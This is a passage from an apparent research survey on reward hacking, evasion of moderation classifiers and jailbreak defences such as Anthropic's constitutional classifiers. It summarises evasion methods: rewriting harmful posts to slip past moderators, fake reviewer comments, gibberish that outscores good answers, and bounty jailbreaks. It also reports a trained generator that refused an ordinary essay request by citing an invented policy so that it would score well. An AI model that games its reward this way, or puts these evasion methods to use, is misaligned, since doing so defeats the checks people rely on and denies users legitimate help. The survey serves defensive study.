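TextFooler, an older classifier attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded at most 20% of the time, as judged by humans. The low figure of 24% probably reflects Llama 405B more than the attack. Bukharin and colleagues note that a language model used as an evaluator may misjudge the same responses as the target.

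For the defense, they trained a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model and attacked it. They added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, with the attacking response marked as worse, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this process, the attack no longer worked. Generators trained with the resulting reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. In a separate test with a gold model, the best gold score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was longer-lasting quality.

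Adv-RM took about three times as much computing time as ordinary training. Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the generator worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The method also can't find a response that both reward models overrate.

### Protection against several attacks at once

Adv-RM defends against one kind of attacker. Tamber and colleagues studied how well such protection works against other kinds, using reward models, retrievers (which find documents for a search) and rerankers (which put those documents in order). All three score texts, so most attacks count as successful when a worse text scores higher than a better one.

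One attack on the reward model edited a rejected response for up to 512 steps until it outscored the preferred one. Another inserted unrelated sentences into preferred responses and counted as a success if the score rose at all. The table gives success rates for a reward model with 3 billion parameters, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on token swaps | Combined training |
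|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93% (98) | 74% (226) | 63% (276) |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 95% (94) | 68% (258) | 65% (272) |
| Swaps that a language model finds plausible | 99% (49) | 97% (76) | 97% (83) |
| Inserted sentences | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% |

Combined training mixed four methods, including training on token swaps and on inserted sentences. It gave the broadest protection, but an attacker with enough steps could still almost always succeed with plausible token swaps. Training against one type of attack sometimes gave better protection against that type but worse protection against others. For rerankers, training on inserted sentences cut the success rate of sentence insertion from 21% to 0.2% but made simple changes to letters and words slightly more effective. Howe and colleagues had found a similar gap in protection when they trained classifiers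 on suffixes and attacked them with prefixes.

Tamber and colleagues then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a Llama chatbot of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash compared its answers with those of a chatbot trained with a standard reward model. With the weaker of two KL penalties, Gemini chose the answers from moderate combined training 46% of the time and the standard chatbot's answers 43% of the time. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46% and 40%. Both differences are small but statistically significant.

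The chatbots trained with the more robust reward models also drifted less from their starting point, which is consistent with less reward hacking but doesn't measure it directly. Stronger adversarial training produced a reward model that fit ordinary preference data worse than the standard one, but Gemini also preferred the chatbot trained with it. The benefit therefore seems to come from robustness and not just from better accuracy on ordinary responses.

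### Gibberish with top scores

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for errors on text far outside ordinary language. They trained a generator to attack a reward model using only that model's scores. They scrambled the generator's output in a fixed way before the reward model scored it, so the model saw no normal sentences. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight of these texts with an answer from GPT-5.

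| Reward model | Mean score, GPT-5 | Mean score, gibberish | Gibberish that outscored GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version | 17.5 | 33.6 / 43.8 | 97.6% / 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen version | 8.1 | 16.9 / 14.8 | 97.9% / 92.9% |

The two figures in each cell are for two ways of scrambling the output. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer edition of the benchmark. It gave random tokens an average score of −3.4 and never scored them above GPT-5's answers, so its errors don't extend to all nonsense. One kind of gibberish also needed its full length of about 2,048 tokens to outscore GPT-5's answers. When Zhang and colleagues cut these texts to 1,792 tokens or fewer, the texts scored below GPT-5's answers on average.

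These are worst-case errors, and ordinary training may never reach them. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty and didn't train a chatbot with either reward model. In the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, a reward advantage of 26 points at β = 0.5 multiplies a text's odds by about 10²³. But if the starting generator gave each of the text's 2,048 tokens a probability of one in ten, the text's starting probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁴⁸. With a KL penalty, the reward model's errors on text that the generator already tends to write are therefore more dangerous.

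### Which errors a generator finds first

Developers also use language models as judges in training, where the judge's written verdict on a response serves as the reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on mathematics problems while a judge compared each answer with the correct one. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as one that only claims to be right. For each kind, they multiplied how often the generator wrote it before this training by how often the judge accepted it.

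In the main experiments, generators came to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs. Multiplying the judge's acceptance rate for each kind of answer by the generator's rate of writing it identified the first kind exploited in all 12 of those runs. The acceptance rate alone identified it in only 6, and the writing rate alone in 2. In one test, the judge accepted one kind of answer 90% of the time and another 61% of the time, but the generator wrote the second kind several times as often and exploited it first.

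This matches the formula, which depends on a response's starting probability as well as its score. It also means that a judge's robustness in training depends on more than the judge itself. The generator beat the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs on hard problems, but beat the less accurate judge in only one. The most common answer can also change later in training, when one that the judge accepts more readily overtakes it.

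Lyu, Zhao and Qin added the worthless answers to the fine-tuning data because only 19 of about 175,000 ordinary responses contained any of them. Without the added answers, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. Larger generators may find errors that these detectors don't cover.

Larger judges can also fail. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), training collapsed and the generator produced short phrases that introduced a solution without giving one. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept rewarding these phrases even though it had the correct answers for comparison.

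### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied tasks with no single correct answer. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges.

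Generators trained with the immediate judges showed the pattern from 2022, with scores from the training judge approaching the maximum while gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Gold scores kept rising when the judges had learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning.

Liu and colleagues found that this apparent success was misleading when they read the responses. Asked for an essay about personal habits, a generator based on Llama 3.1 refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays and added a note praising the refusal. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected followed a similar pattern. The gold judge still gave such responses high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this tactic. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which rated the generator's creative writing above a baseline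 model's about 90% of the time on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses didn't predict whether training generators with it would improve them. An immediate judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 for agreement, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. Yet the gold judge's scores fell for generators trained with the immediate judge and rose for those trained with the reasoning judge.

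The result also casts doubt on the common practice of using a gold model to measure reward hacking. If the gold model shares the training judge's errors, a rising gold score may be a sign of hacking. Gao and colleagues' gold models and Tamber and colleagues' comparison with Gemini could have the same problem, though neither shows such an obvious failure.

### What a robust reward model guarantees in training

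Howe and colleagues expected their findings on classifiers to extend to reward models. Adversarial training does seem to follow a similar pattern, since it helps most against attacks that resemble those used in training. A lower bound on the generator's behavior needs a stronger condition.

Suppose the reward model's score is within ε of the true score for every response to every training prompt. Then, for any generator, the objective computed with the model's scores is within ε of the true objective. A generator that is optimal for the reward model therefore falls at most 2ε short of the best possible value of the true objective.

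This lower bound is valid, but its condition is far from met. For the Llama reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, gibberish outscored good answers by 26 points on average. If the gibberish deserved no more than the good answers, the model's error must reach at least 13 points somewhere, and the bound then allows a loss of 26 points, which makes it useless. A small average error on ordinary responses doesn't help, because training moves toward the responses that the reward model overrates most.

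A developer can still hope for a reward model that is accurate on the text the generator is likely to produce. The results of Bukharin and colleagues and of Tamber and colleagues support that hope, but those of Liu and colleagues show how it can fail. Robust reward models probably reduce reward hacking, but how much depends on the generator, the prompts and the length of training.

### Why jailbreaks can survive a perfect reward model

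The link to jailbreaks is much weaker. Bukharin and colleagues report that adversarial training changed their reward model's score on RewardBench's safety questions from 85.4% to 85.1%, but that score measures the reward model's own choices. Neither they nor Tamber and colleagues tried to jailbreak the generators they trained.

We should also expect little robustness in principle from optimizing against a reward model, because the objective averages over the training distribution *P*, and a prompt with zero probability under *P* contributes nothing. Suppose two generators behave identically on every training prompt, but one answers a particular jailbreak with working instructions for a weapon while the other refuses. If that jailbreak never occurs in training, the objective has the same value for both, even if a perfect reward model would have given the harmful answer a terrible score.

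A network applies some of what it learns to new prompts, so good training may well make it refuse unfamiliar jailbreaks. But that depends on how the network generalizes, because the reward model cannot correct mistakes on prompts that never appear in training. Very rare prompts pose nearly the same problem. Each run by Lyu, Zhao and Qin sampled 9,600 prompts, so a one-in-a-million prompt would have about a 1% chance of appearing once.

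A similar gap exists for responses, because the reward model never scores a harmful opening that the generator has stopped writing. The formula for the optimum never reduces a possible response's probability to zero. If a harmful answer scores 10 points below a refusal and β is 0.5, training multiplies its odds relative to the refusal by e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths. The answer becomes extremely unlikely on this prompt but remains possible, which Su and colleagues assumed in their proof that jailbreaks exist.

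Developers can add known jailbreaks to the training prompts, which improves behavior on those jailbreaks and perhaps on similar ones. The reward model must then be robust enough to recognize a harmful answer despite the jailbreak, because training would amplify any answer it overrates.

Reward hacking can make a generator look safer. The Llama generator that refused to write an essay might do very well on a jailbreak test that counts only refusals, even though it had become nearly useless. To compare reward models fairly, researchers would train two generators from the same starting point on the same prompts, changing only the reward model. They would then try new jailbreaks on both and check how often each refused harmless requests.

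After training, the reward model is usually not used when the chatbot answers. A developer could use it to pick the best of several responses, but if all were harmful, it would pick a harmful one. It could stop a harmful answer to a new jailbreak only if it blocked responses that scored below a threshold. It would then be an output filter, and the filter bound would apply to it.

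## Robustness tests of moderation classifiers

Calculating the filter bound requires a miss rate, which a developer can only measure by testing the filter against deliberate attempts to get harmful text past it. Benchmarks for moderation classifiers start with a set of harmful texts. A person or program rewrites each text, the classifier labels the new version, and a separate check determines whether that version is still harmful and readable. A rewrite succeeds only if it gets past the classifier and passes the check.

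Tests need to check that rewritten texts are still harmful, because the easiest way to get a harmful text past a filter is to remove the harm. Suppose a filter catches 100 insulting posts and a program rewrites them so that 60 get through. If 20 of those 60 are no longer insulting, the filter correctly passed them, and the attack success rate is 40%, not 60%. A check that is too strict makes the measured rate too low, because it discards rewrites that readers would still find insulting.

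*Same Attack, Different Judge* compares eight systems for judging whether text is harmful. The researchers had a language model translate harmful requests into Chinese, but it silently refused 43% of them. One judge then appeared to miss 8% of the requests it had caught in English, while general language models used as judges appeared to miss 23% to 38%. Once every request had been translated, all six judges missed between 8% and 14%. The general models had probably been passing the translator's refusals, which contain nothing harmful.

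### OpenAI's older and newer moderation models

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 2025 test of hate speech detectors by Shen and colleagues. The test starts with 120 hateful texts that language models wrote and the detectors flagged. Five attack programs then alter the texts by adding typos, swapping words or paraphrasing. Between the two tests, OpenAI replaced its text-moderation model with omni-moderation, so the repeat also shows whether the newer model is harder to evade.

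The newer model, omni-moderation, was modestly harder to fool than text-moderation. Attack success rates against the two models differed by about 5 percentage points on average, and most were lower for omni-moderation. One exception was TextFooler, which succeeded 1.7 points more often against omni-moderation. But TextFooler often changed the words that named the targeted group, so some of its rewrites may no longer have been hate speech. When Becker and colleagues barred it from changing those words, it succeeded 13 points less often against omni-moderation than against text-moderation.

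The choice of texts also affected the results. Shen and colleagues had selected the 120 texts with a lower threshold for text-moderation than they later used to score the attacks, so six of the texts (5%) counted as successful attacks before anyone had changed them. That share is about the same as the average difference between the two models, so it could explain part of the improvement, but not the 13-point drop. On 120 newly drawn texts, attack success rates averaged about 6 points lower than in the original study.

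Omni-moderation is still easy to fool. Even the least effective attack, which only alters characters, succeeded 71% of the time on the original texts and 67% on the new ones. About 80% of its successful rewrites were still equally hateful, so its success rate on the original texts would be about 57% if only those rewrites counted. Paraphrasing changed the meaning more. Of ten paraphrases checked by hand in the attack on Perspective, Google's detector, four were no longer hateful and five no longer targeted the same group. Samples of ten give only a rough idea of these rates.

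### Attacks that learn from the moderator

Someone whose post is blocked can reword it and try again. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 5,002 texts that moderation on Chinese online platforms had missed until users reported them. The texts include spam, abuse, pornography, gambling promotions and advertising that breaks platform rules. A language model rewrites groups of similar texts, gets feedback on which ones the moderator blocks and why, and revises its approach over 12 rounds. The model also scores whether each rewrite keeps its harmful meaning.

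The moderators were language models instructed to block or pass each text. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but for about 73% of the texts, each let through a version that kept the harmful meaning. This rate averaged 80.3% across seven leading models and 91.2% across six smaller ones.

These figures are shares of all the texts, including those the moderators missed before rewriting, so they are not attack success rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 37.1% of the texts before rewriting. If it also missed all of those after rewriting, the attack success rate on the texts it originally caught would be about 57%.

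The result also depends heavily on the model that runs the attack. Jian and colleagues kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator and replaced the model that did the rewriting, the scoring of meaning and the revising of the approach:

| Model running the attack | Harmful texts that got past Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| None, original texts | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |

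GPT-5.5 refused, gave a warning or produced an acceptable text for 79.49% of the requests. Posting the original texts would have worked about three times as well as having GPT-5.5 rewrite them. Qwen3-32B's rewrites did barely better than the originals. The 12.29% mostly reflects GPT-5.5's reluctance to help, so it is weak evidence that Gemini is a robust moderator. A more capable attacker might also exceed the 73.0%. Each attacking model scored its own rewrites, so some of the differences between them may come from the scoring.

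Jian and colleagues also had people check 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They found harmful meaning in 84% of the rewrites that the automatic check had counted as successes and in 77% of those it had rejected. The researchers therefore call their success rates a conservative lower bound. Whether that holds for a particular moderator depends on how many rewrites of each kind got past it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 73.0%, and counting only 84% of those successes lowers it to about 61%. For 73.0% to be a lower bound, the rejected rewrites would have to add at least 12 points, which would require at least 15% of all the texts to have passed moderation and then failed the automatic check.

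Rewrites designed to fool one of the three best moderators also got past another of the three 49% to 55% of the time. These moderators missed 32% to 37% of the original texts, so the rewriting accounts for only part of that success rate.

### Making harmless content look harmful

Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for false alarms. Attackers may also want to cause false alarms, for example to get a rival's harmless posts removed.

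Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tried to make language-model moderators pass hateful posts and flag harmless ones. On some platforms, a language model judges a post, a human reviewer comments on the judgment, and the model then decides again. The researchers left the posts unchanged but invented reviewer comments that argued for the wrong label. The table shows accuracy on a set of posts with many examples of implicit hate, before and after the strongest attack overall.

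| Moderator | Hateful posts judged correctly | Harmless posts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76% → 61% | 77% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 86% → 61% | 67% → 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% → 57% | 36% → 2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73% → 70% | 71% → 15% |

On average, accuracy fell by 69.7% of its starting value on harmless posts and by 23.1% on hateful ones. Relative figures exaggerate the contrast for Qwen3-8B because it misjudged most harmless posts from the start. In percentage points, it lost slightly more accuracy on hateful posts. Llama 3.1 was easier to push toward passing hateful posts than toward flagging harmless ones, so which error is easier to induce depends on the model.

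A single accuracy figure can hide a bias toward one label. Lu and colleagues tried to protect Qwen3-8B by adding a second comment that supported the correct label, and its overall accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 52%. But the model now called almost everything hateful, so it judged 99.9% of hateful posts correctly and only 3% of harmless ones.

These attacks require access to the reviewer's channel, which ordinary users don't have. Text in the request itself can also cause false alarms. *Same Attack, Different Judge* tested harmless requests with and without a remark that their wording might sound alarming but was legitimate. Three judges from the GLM family of language models flagged 9% to 12% of the requests without the remark and 19% to 31% with it. The other three judges' rates barely changed.

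In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary pictures so slightly that people would not notice, and safety filters for images and text then flagged them as unsafe. The attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on four filters, even though the attacker did not know what text a user would submit with the picture. In the scenario they describe, an attacker shares such pictures online, and people who use them in legitimate requests get blocked. The attack needs white-box access and works on images, so the success rates may not carry over to text classifiers.

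The filter bound does not limit false alarms, because a mistake by the filter alone is enough to make a guarded system block a harmless request. Adding a filter can therefore make a system harder to jailbreak while also letting attackers disrupt it by triggering false alarms.

### Dedicated classifiers and general language models

In early 2025, general language models recognized harmful prompts better than many dedicated filters did. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), by the French AI safety organization CeSIA, compares the two on a benchmark called BELLS. BELLS has 990 plainly worded prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 versions altered or disguised with jailbreak methods. CeSIA simply asked the general models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

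Two dedicated products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, detected none of the plainly worded prompts in some of the most dangerous categories, such as hacking. Some products flagged every request inside a familiar jailbreak template, even one for a hot chocolate recipe. They seemed to detect the template rather than harmful content. Similarly, the Vicuna judges in Brown and colleagues' experiments flagged harmless requests that carried an attack suffix.

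The products' different purposes explain part of the gap, since Prompt Guard is meant to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, not harmful topics. CeSIA responds that a filter in real use has to handle both. Llama Guard is meant to detect harmful content, but it also did worse than every general model on the plainly worded prompts. The overall BELLS score favored the dedicated products in one respect, because it excluded harmless prompts inside jailbreaks and so didn't penalize the hot chocolate error.

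Training a model for moderation does not necessarily make it robust. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. After 12 rounds of rewriting, the share of harmful texts that got through fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (October 2026) reported more mixed results from a comparison of five general language models, two dedicated classifiers and Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI. Jev returns probabilities for answers to questions that the developer sets, and writes no text. The table shows results for Jev and the general models on 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones and 100 phishing emails. The attack on requests adds a sentence asking only why someone might do the harmful thing, and the attack on emails adds false labels saying the email is safe.

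| Judge | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Attack success, requests | Phishing emails caught | Attack success, phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 9% | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 56% | 64% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 54% | 61% | 28% |
| Three GLM models | 81–89% | 9–12% | 15–28% | 77–81% | 8–11% |

Jev resisted the attack on requests best, but it also flagged harmless requests most often. The GLM models caught more phishing emails than Jev and were harder to fool. The researchers suggest that Jev does well when there is a clear rule to check, and worse when it has to weigh an email's sender, links and tone together. They tested only one task of the second kind, so this explanation is tentative. Jev's advantage on requests may also be fragile. Asking for an explanation, without the teaching purpose stated in the full attack, lowered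 Jev's average severity score to 2.23, just above the blocking threshold of 2.

The researchers work at Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory. The paper mentions no tie to TypeSafe AI, though it has no statement on funding or conflicts of interest.

Similar attacks had opposite effects on the two dedicated classifiers. Llama Guard 3 caught 52% of the phishing emails, but then missed 62% of those emails when the attacker added a claim that the email was only a training example. A similar claim raised Prompt Guard 2's detection rate for text with injected instructions from 66% to 100%. A classifier's robustness therefore depends more on what its developers trained it to recognize than on whether it is a dedicated classifier.

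### What a label reveals about a written answer

When a general language model is used as a moderator, the same network could also answer the user. Its labels therefore offer some evidence of which requests for help it would detect as harmful, but they don't show what it would write in response.

CeSIA tested whether models act on their own judgments of harmfulness by asking them to classify prompts and also to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of the prompts, and Mistral Large and Grok-2 on more than half. These figures include prompts that a model called harmful but answered, and prompts that it called harmless but refused. A model's labels can therefore overstate or understate its safety as a generator.

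Jian and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 both as a moderator and as the model running the attack. As a moderator, it let through 73.1% of the texts after rewriting. As the attacker, it declined to produce a usable rewrite for most requests. These results do not show that GPT-5.5 is more robust as a generator, because the moderator had to recognize harm that an attacker had disguised over many rounds, while the rewriting requests were not jailbreaks designed to overcome the model's refusals.

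Becker and colleagues found a similar contrast when they asked language models to write new hateful texts, using the original study's prompts and two jailbreaks. GPT-4 had produced 312 hateful texts in that study but now produced none, while the moderation models were still easy to fool. OpenAI may simply have blocked those two jailbreaks, which had been known for some time, whereas the attacks on the moderation models kept adjusting each text to the model's responses.

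A wrong label may not lead to a harmful answer. The sentence that got 56% of blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra asks why someone might do something harmful, not how to do it. Passing the request does little harm unless the chatbot behind the judge also gives instructions, in which case the judge has made a serious mistake. *Same Attack, Different Judge* recorded only the judges' decisions, so it does not show which kind of answer would follow.

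Brown and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by testing Vicuna as both a judge and a generator on the same attacked requests. A stricter test would use separate attacks designed for each role and include a check of whether the answers are actually harmful.

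## Classifiers in deployed systems

Anthropic and OpenAI train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and also use classifiers to guard them. In early 2025, Anthropic described one such system in enough detail to trace how it handles a request.

### One request from prompt to log

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to purify a certain chemical. An input classifier scores the prompt. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses without passing the prompt to the generator. Otherwise the generator starts writing. It may refuse because of its own training, but if it answers, an output classifier scores the text so far after every token. The system stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

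Checking an answer as it is generated spares users a wait, but they keep any text shown before the classifier flags the answer. If the score crosses the threshold at token 120 of a 300-token answer, the user has already received the first 119 tokens. The software around the classifier also has to work. In the first tests of Anthropic's system, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one tester's report look like a complete success. This error broke the filter bound's assumption that the system blocks everything the filter flags.

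After a conversation, the developer can review the logs. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) suggests looking for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a gap. A review can't take back an answer, but it may lead to a ban before the user has collected everything a dangerous project requires.

### Training from written rules

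*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper behind the post, describes training both classifiers mainly on examples written by language models. The researchers started from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is allowed. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote questions for every category, then harmless and harmful answers to them. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a language model write new attacks. They also included a large pool of harmless questions to keep false alarms down. When a new danger emerges, a developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

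The output classifier has to judge an unfinished answer, although each training label describes a whole one. Let *z*ₜ be its raw score after token *t*, and let σ convert this score to a number between 0 and 1. By the end of training, the classifier's prediction after token *T* is the highest score so far:

max σ(*z*ₜ) over all *t* ≤ *T*

Training the classifier on the highest token score matches how the deployed system works, because one high score permanently stops the answer. But only the highest-scoring token then affects each update, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore first train on every token's score and gradually shift to the maximum.

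Larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of rewriting the examples improved detection at a fixed false positive rate. Size had a more consistent effect than Howe and colleagues found in classifiers not trained on attacks.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic's main concern was a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Someone without expertise who wants to build a weapon has to complete many steps and can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model treats the steps as independent, so it underestimates the attacker's chance if a jailbreak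 that works on one question usually works on the next.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic cites more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across all their reports.

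The most successful participants mainly exploited the scoring. They reworded harmful questions into mostly harmless ones, or elicited very long answers that scored points because of their length. Their partial successes therefore probably overstate how much help an attacker would have received.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and rules that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks of kinds absent from the classifiers' training data. Claude blocked 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.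 They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Covering more kinds of harm raised the false positive rate. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

A separate test measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from the red teaming. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier to the safety-trained model cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier too cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions. For this 2024 model, the classifiers stopped far more of these attacks than safety training did.

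Anthropic also tested the system against people, who could adapt their attacks to it, unlike the jailbreaks in the automated test. For a week in February 2025, it let the public try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

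The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after the first success. Even so, some of the few hundred motivated participants got past classifiers that had blocked 95% of a fixed set of jailbreaks.

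### False alarms when attacks are rare

Very few users ask a chatbot for help with weapons, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

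Fewer than 1% of the 10,094 blocked requests are harmful. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five correct blocks and leave the 9,999 false alarms unchanged. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would reduce the false alarms to about 500.

A second check can achieve such a cut without much extra computation. Suppose a fast first classifier has a low threshold, so that it flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones (99,990 requests). The system passes these flagged requests, about a tenth of the traffic, to a slower, more accurate classifier. If this second classifier flags 96% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones, the system blocks 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones.

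In practice, the second classifier's task is harder than in this example, because the harmless requests that reach it are the ones the first classifier flagged as suspicious, such as a toxicologist's question about a poison. If the second classifier flagged 5% of them instead of 0.5%, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms. It also can't catch a harmful request that the first classifier missed, so the first classifier's threshold has to stay low.

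### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt Anthropic's system around two-stage checking. They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Some answers, such as the coded ones Glukhov and colleagues considered, look harmless without the prompt.

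The exchange classifier cost about 50% more than the two classifiers it replaced. To save computation, the researchers added a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on about 10% of traffic. They later replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a formula that computes a score from the generator's own internal activations:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

Here *h*ₜ holds the activations from all layers at token *t*, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The generator already computes *h*ₜ to generate text, so the probe adds almost no computation. A probe of this kind on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

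#### Training a probe on unfinished answers

The probe has the same difficulty with unfinished answers as the earlier output classifier. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless words, but only one may later turn harmful. If both are equally common, ordinary training pushes the probe to predict a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's score over the last 16 tokens and weight each token's training loss in proportion to the exponential of that average. A token with an average score of −3 gets about 1/400 of the weight of a token with an average score of 3, so scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which discourages false alarms.

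The probe performed about as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The probe and the classifier had less overlap in their errors than two separate classifiers did, similar to the pattern in Zhao and colleagues' comparison of chatbots' own harm signals with Llama Guard 3.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides on the basis of

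0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, so a strong classifier score can override the probe's.

#### Lower cost and fewer jailbreaks

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

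| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the drop in compute. The last design here would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model, assuming the first added about as much as the 2025 design, which added 23.7%. Part of the saving comes from newer models and more efficient software.

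The evidence that the last design is harder to break is weaker, because it rests on one jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of attacks. If the last design were as easy to break as the first, and attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The guarded models and test questions also changed between some comparisons. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the last design. Experts outside the bounty program found some for the design with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

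Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. At these rates, a million exchanges would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 400 refusals would be false alarms.

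Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions when asked normally, but only 32.3% when the researchers wrapped the questions in one such jailbreak and 49% with another. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

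### One Claude model under two sets of safeguards

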